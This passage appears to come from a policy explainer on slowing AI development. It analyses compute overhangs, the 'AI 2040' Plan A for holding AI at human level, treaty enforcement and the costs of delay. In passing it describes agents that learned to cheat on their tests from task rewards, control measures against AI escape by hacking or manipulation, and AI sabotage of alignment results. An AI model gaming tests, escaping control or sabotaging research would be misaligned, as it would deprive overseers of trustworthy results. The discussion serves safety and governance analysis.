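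The last objection seems the most serious for misalignment. A developer that had reached the pretraining limit could keep improving its model by rewarding it for completing tasks, and OpenAI's agents learned some of their more elaborate cheating from such rewards. The limit could then slow progress a little while shifting it towards the stage of training where models learn to game their tests. A broader index of capability would reduce this problem but be easier to dispute. Whichever measure developers use, the delay depends on where they set the limits and how quickly they let each other pass them.

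### Overhang

Developers may build up an overhang of unused chips and ideas during a slowdown, and using it afterward can erase some of the delay. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a limit on training computation to cause rapid progress later. The limit has to end suddenly or someone has to evade it, and progress has to be able to catch up to where it would have been without the limit.

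Effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, with better algorithms contributing roughly a factor of three and more computation the other 3.3. Suppose developers stop all capability research and training for a year but keep adding chips at the usual rate. When they resume, they will have 3.3 times as much computation but no better algorithms. The extra computation is worth about six months of ordinary progress, so once they complete a larger training run, the pause will have delayed them by only about six months. If they also kept working on algorithms during the pause, they could recover nearly the whole year.

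Such a jump could defeat existing safety methods, and the stored chips could also shorten the interval. If a pause ends just before early transformative AI arrives, developers can run 3.3 times as many AI researchers from the first day as they could have without the pause. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* similarly argues that a pause that ends before the critical period may leave people with the same amount of time during that period, or less.

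A 15% cap would leave developers much more to draw on if it ended suddenly than a waiting period would. A waiting period leaves few chips idle, and when it ended, developers could immediately start using only the last few months' models. annawang would let training continue during the wait, partly to avoid a backlog of untested algorithms. If the cap ended overnight, the company in Larsen and Dean's example could take chips back from its customers and have more than four times as much computing power for capability research, not counting any chips it had bought in the meantime.

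Governments could limit the jump by easing such a cap gradually. Raising it by about 13% a month would take the company from 15% back to 64% over a year. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* favours adjustable measures, such as caps that rise at a variable rate or taxes that regulators can change, partly because nobody knows in advance when slowing down will matter most. A gradual release works only if the rule stays in force throughout, and a court ruling or a change of government could end a cap in a day.

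## The case for and against holding AI at human level

Developers could also lengthen the interval by pausing partway through it. They would build AI about as capable as the best human experts, keep it at that level, use it for alignment research, and go on to superintelligence only when they knew how to do so safely. Systems at this level could do a lot of useful work, and people might still be able to contain them.

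The AI Futures Project published the most detailed version of this strategy, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In its Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan is a recommendation rather than a forecast, though the group thinks it plausible enough to aim for. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen, a co-author, wants to spread the development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

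### Plan A, stage by stage

In the story, the American government makes only good decisions. Everyone else behaves as the authors would expect in real life, which includes trying to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the main stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

| Period | What the two governments do | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020s | Agree on joint regulation and take control of nearly all AI chips | Close to setting off an intelligence explosion |
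| Early 2030s | Allow training under a shared capability ceiling, which they raise together | Approaches the level of top human experts |
| Mid-2030s | Stop raising the ceiling | Matches top human geniuses and works on alignment |
| Around 2040 | Hand some powers to AI once they are very certain it is aligned | Becomes superintelligent soon afterwards |

The agreement has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Only a few factories can make AI chips, so the two countries can control new chips fairly easily. They would trace existing chips through customer records and the huge amounts of electricity that data centres use. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips this way. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. Some of the monitoring technology doesn't exist yet, and Alexander expects it to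 take one or two years to develop.

In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, all new training stops while the countries negotiate. When it resumes, companies have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but they keep the weights secret. In the scenario's default future, only two months separate TED-AI from superintelligence, so a hidden project that obtained the weights of a sufficiently capable model could probably reach superintelligence very quickly. Plan A extends the two-month gap to about five years.

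After the hold, people give the AIs final control over things like nuclear weapons only when they are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, and nobody yet has a test that could justify so much certainty. Human leaders continue to make day-to-day policy. Moving on to superintelligence also requires an alignment method that works on systems far beyond human level. In the story, that move comes soon after the handover in 2040. Alexander thinks that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should let them have it, because aligned AIs would by then be guarding against the wars and broken treaties that make waiting dangerous.

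### Plans that stop earlier or don't stop

The scenario also sketches some alternatives, which Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. In Plan B, the United States sabotages other countries' projects to gain time. In Plan C, the leading developer uses its lead to work on safety. Plan D is a race to superintelligence, and Plan S shuts down frontier development.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a detailed proposal close to Plan S. Its draft treaty would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people had developed proper safeguards. Countries would build up to the full agreement in stages.

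The choice between Plan A and Plan S depends mainly on how long an agreement would last and how much help more capable AI would be with safety. The AI Futures Project thinks even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within a decade or so. If the agreement won't last, people have to use the time well, and AI at the level of top experts could help them do that. Soares, who prefers Plan S, expects people who use AI to work on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He still thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

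Carlsmith uses the term "capability restraint" for all such measures. He separates "red-lighting" (stopping dangerous progress) from "green-lighting" (approving the next step once it is safe enough). Red-lighting alone is simpler, but he doubts that countries could keep it up for decades, so he wants alignment research on real systems to continue throughout. He thinks each new level of capability should have its own safety standard, and that it is misleading to imagine one long pause that solves alignment for good. He also thinks regulators should be able to adjust the standards if an unapproved project is catching up.

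Plan A's rising ceiling fits this description well. Carlsmith warns that countries may be unable to evaluate each other's AI without sharing sensitive information about how it works, and Plan A's published algorithms also address this difficulty.

Amodei opposes a general pause and wants to pace AI development instead. His proposed waiting period would probably lengthen the time between a SAR and TED-AI by three months or less, while Plan A would hold AI near the TED-AI level for years.

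### Why a pause may be possible

A common argument against any pause is that each country gains by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith gives a counterexample in which the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

When the rival is rushing, the country has good reason to rush too. If the rival holds back, the better choice depends on v, the value to the country of sharing the world with its rival, on a scale where extinction is 0 and dominating the world is 1. Rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9v, so the country should keep the agreement if v is more than about 0.56, provided it can tell that its rival is keeping it too.

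Carlsmith doesn't claim that the real incentives are this favourable. A government that doesn't believe in the danger might race anyway. But expecting the other side to cheat can itself cause a race, which is a good reason not to dismiss an agreement before anyone has tried to negotiate one.

### Whether AI can stay at human level

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post objects that millions of AIs at the level of top human experts couldn't work for years without producing superintelligence, and expects it within a few years of the plan's start, long before 2040. The objection is serious because the feedback loop in AI research would still exist during the hold, and someone would have to stop people and AI systems from using it.

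Plan A relies partly on publication to slow algorithmic progress. A company has less reason to pay for a discovery if its competitors get it for free. But in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter recounts the argument that freedom to publish attracts researchers, as it did at DeepMind and the early OpenAI. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, reportedly found this compelling and agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators.

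Another commenter doubts that they could, and imagines how an attempt might fail. An Indian company publishes a paper on making its AI smoother to use. Academics notice that the AI also seems smarter, and complain that the paper is too vague for them to reproduce the method. The American regulator has 200 staff and many unrelated complaints to handle. By the time its talks with India make progress, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. A month later, a test suggests that the technique may have made AI more inclined to scheme, and the president has to threaten other countries to make them stop using it.

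The commenter thinks this kind of regulation could slow progress by a factor of two at most. By that estimate, if nothing else slowed progress, the two months between TED-AI and superintelligence would become at most four months, far short of five years. The commenter would rather control chips and chip factories, because governments are better at controlling physical objects. That seems right, but a limit on chips wouldn't hold AI at a fixed level if algorithms kept improving.

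AI abilities develop unevenly, so a system can be at human level in some areas and well above it in others. A ceiling based on average ability would allow a system that was far better than top experts at breaking into computers. Regulators would need separate limits for the most dangerous abilities, even if those limits made the AI less useful for research.

In the same discussion, a defender of Plan A replied that if people can't contain AI at the level of top experts, they should pause at whatever lower level they can contain, and that if alignment takes longer than a couple of years, the pause should last longer. This answers the objection in principle, but pausing at a lower level would mean getting less help from AI, and a longer pause would strain the agreement more.

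### Whether people can rely on the AI they hold

The hold depends on *control*, which means preventing AI systems from doing serious harm even if they try to. In Plan A, the network connections out of the data centres are so slow that copying a model's weights through them would take decades. Guards search people for storage devices, and AIs from other companies and countries watch everything each system does. Researchers build some misaligned AIs on purpose, under very tight security, to test whether these AIs could escape through hacking or manipulation. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence.

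Control measures that can keep an AI from escaping can't keep it from giving bad advice. Alignment results have to leave the data centre to be useful, and Soares distrusts these results. If people fail to spot sabotage or mistakes in them, a long hold at human level could end with everyone confident in a method that fails on superintelligence.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives its main worry as a harmful AI design getting through all the safeguards, and answers that the present situation is worse. This is a fair reply to anyone who would otherwise race, because in a race the same design could appear with fewer safeguards and far less time to find it. For example, the 200 human reviewers in the earlier example could check about 1,700 alignment projects in two months and 52,000 in five years. The reply is weaker against Soares, who would rather not build the AI at all.

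Plan A also uses the held AIs outside the laboratory. They become able to do most white-collar jobs, and AI forecasters advise voters and politicians. Using AI only for safety research during the hold would require fewer copies in fewer roles, which would lower the state risk. But it would also give up much of the economic growth that is supposed to keep people willing to wait.

### How much of a lead one developer can spend

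Without an agreement, a careful developer can hold its AI at human level only until its rivals catch up. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". Its advantage is that one company can do it without anyone's permission, but the leading American companies are probably only weeks apart. The AI Futures Project thinks that if those companies all stopped together, Chinese developers would take about a year to catch up.

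A developer with so little time has to decide when to use it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains why, for Plan C, the roadmap recommends against pausing at the point when the developer might lose control of anything smarter. The developer can probably reduce the total risk by accepting some danger of losing control earlier on, so that it has more time later to make sure it can safely hand over to AI. If it had six months and used all of them at the first sign of danger, it would have none left for the handover.

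Two kinds of developer are exceptions. One has a large enough lead to pause at both points. The other has such bad security that its foreign rivals progress mainly by stealing its work. This developer gives up almost nothing by slowing down early, because its rivals can't easily get far ahead of what they are copying.

The general advice may be correct for a developer that will stop later, but it depends on the kind of last-minute promise that Carlsmith thinks people are right to distrust. He also considers a company dropping out of the race entirely. It could then put more of its resources into safety research for everyone's benefit, though the companies still racing would remain dangerous.

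### If the agreement collapses

Plan A makes a later race much faster, because computing power keeps growing while regulators hold back algorithms. In Davidson's calculation in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year before the agreement would therefore take about two weeks if the agreement broke down in 2033 (5² = 25 times as fast), and less than a day in 2040 (5⁴ = 625 times as fast). A country that broke the agreement could also immediately use all the published techniques that regulators had banned.

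Under the plan, this would be enforced through Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, within reach of each other's armed forces, so that either country could destroy the other's data centres if it cheated. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from the other country.

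Davidson doubts that a government would destroy a cheater's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it attacks. Here, the same fear would protect the cheater, because a government that attacked would expect to lose its own data centres. The attacker would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the cheater from rebuilding, and by then these would make up most of the economy. A few days of hesitation might give the cheater enough time to build superintelligence.

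He suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but people would be trusting AI with an act of war before they had met Plan A's own condition for giving it control of weapons.

Whether the danger of a collapse outweighs the benefit of the agreement depends on how bad things would be without one. Let d be the risk of catastrophe with no agreement, h the risk if an agreement holds, and k the risk if it collapses. An agreement reduces the total risk as long as the chance of collapse is below

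(d − h) / (k − h)

If the chance of losing control of AI is 50% in a race, 10% under an agreement that holds and 80% under one that collapses, the agreement is worth having unless its chance of collapse is above 57%. If those risks are only 10%, 3% and 60%, the limit is 12%. These invented numbers show why people who agree about the weaknesses of Plan A can still disagree about whether to try it. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not in a race, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, so he can accept a fairly fragile agreement.

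Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A but would start by freezing computing power and letting algorithms improve slowly. If that went badly, countries could still add chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. But algorithms leak to hidden projects more easily than hardware does, and AI improved this way may reason in a form people can't read.

A commenter on the scenario proposes going further and dismantling the chip industry, including the chipmaking machines and the teams that know how to build them. If the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding might take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another one. A defender of Plan A concedes that this could be as good as Plan A or better. But a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world with hardly any other chips.

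### If an efficient algorithm spreads

Algorithms are harder to monitor than chips, and Carlsmith points out that each algorithmic improvement makes any chips outside the agreement more powerful. Suppose a country hides the 1.5% of chips that inspectors can't find. Algorithms would have to become about 67 times as efficient before the hidden chips could do what all the world's chips could do when the agreement began. If efficiency kept tripling every year, as it has recently, this would take less than four years. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. That estimate is plausible only if the agreement greatly slows algorithmic progress.

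The improvement might also come all at once. One commenter expects researchers to discover and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman even on modest hardware, which would make inspections of large data centres nearly useless. The commenter wants governments to restrict publication, as the United States has long done for military radar, and to let only people with security clearance do advanced AI research.

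A critic of this idea objects that, after the discovery, inspectors from both countries would know the algorithm, so either government could secretly run a superintelligence. The commenter concedes that human extinction would still be very likely and says the main benefit of secrecy is delay. Secrecy would also make it harder for outside researchers to judge whether an AI system is safe.

A better reply may be that most algorithmic progress, about 90% by one estimate in the discussion, depends on large amounts of computing power. That would make a sudden breakthrough on modest hardware less likely, though a decade or more is a long time to rely on that. Even gradual progress limits how long any hold can last, because once someone can train dangerous AI on an ordinary university's computers, no inspection regime could find every project. Alexander therefore wants people to get what they need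 from the agreement within a decade or two.

### What a delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Bostrom compares building it to having dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately gives people more years on average than never launching it when

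(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence raised the 40 years only to 60, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom compares launching now with never launching, so his comparison isn't an argument against holding AI at human level. When he allows for waiting to make superintelligence safer, he often recommends moving quickly to human-level AI, then pausing briefly before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Plan A also pauses near human level, but for much longer. Bostrom stresses that he left out other important considerations, including how to minimise the risk to humanity's whole future.

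The AI Futures Project replies that a hold needn't delay most of the benefits. Rodriguez and Cox write that the economy in Plan A still roughly doubles every year during the slowdown, and Alexander expects AI below superintelligence to cure cancer by 2035. Mowshowitz finds the economic forecasts too optimistic but thinks the plan would still work if growth were much slower.

Holding AI at human level would be hardest to justify if superintelligence weren't coming soon anyway. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is unsure whether it will arrive soon. He suggests the two sides agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make everyone more open to a pause. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts people would honour the agreement, because they have ignored many such warning signs before.

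A pause can also shift power. Carlsmith worries that international restraint tends to concentrate control over AI, and that democracies might unwisely give up an advantage to authoritarian governments. Davidson adds that Plan A would bring China nearly level in chips and algorithms, which would put it in a much stronger position if the agreement collapsed without the data centres being destroyed.

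### Months, years or decades

Bostrom usually favours a pause of months or a few years, Carlsmith favours at least a few years, and Plan S could last for decades. Much of this disagreement comes from what each of them counts as the cost of waiting. Suppose the risk from superintelligence is 30% when the hold begins and falls by a sixth every year, and that a successful superintelligence would end the yearly hazard of waiting, h. If p is the risk that remains, Binder's rule from the earlier example makes another year worthwhile roughly as long as

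0.18 × p / (1 − p) > h

(The 0.18 is the continuous rate of decline that cuts the risk by a sixth in a year.)

| What could go wrong while people wait | Yearly hazard | Best length of hold |
|---|---|---|
| An existential catastrophe from something other than AI, on Carlsmith's rough figure | 0.1% | 22 years |
| An average person dies, at today's worldwide death rate | 0.75% | 11 years |
| An average person dies, with 40 years left to live | 2.5% | 5 years |
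| The held AI causes a catastrophe, at 0.5% a month | 6% | 1 year |

Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future should therefore accept a much longer hold than someone who counts only the people alive today. Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight and thinks a wise, well-coordinated world would hold back for several years. But he objects to demands for near-certainty before AI development resumes. In this example, even someone worried only about humanity's survival should go ahead once the risk has fallen to about 0.5%, because waiting is then more dangerous than going ahead.

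The hazard from the held AI shortens the best hold more than any other factor. At 0.5% a month, the best hold lasts about a year, however much people value the future. A hold as long as Plan A's makes sense here only if control keeps the hazard to roughly 0.2% a month or less.
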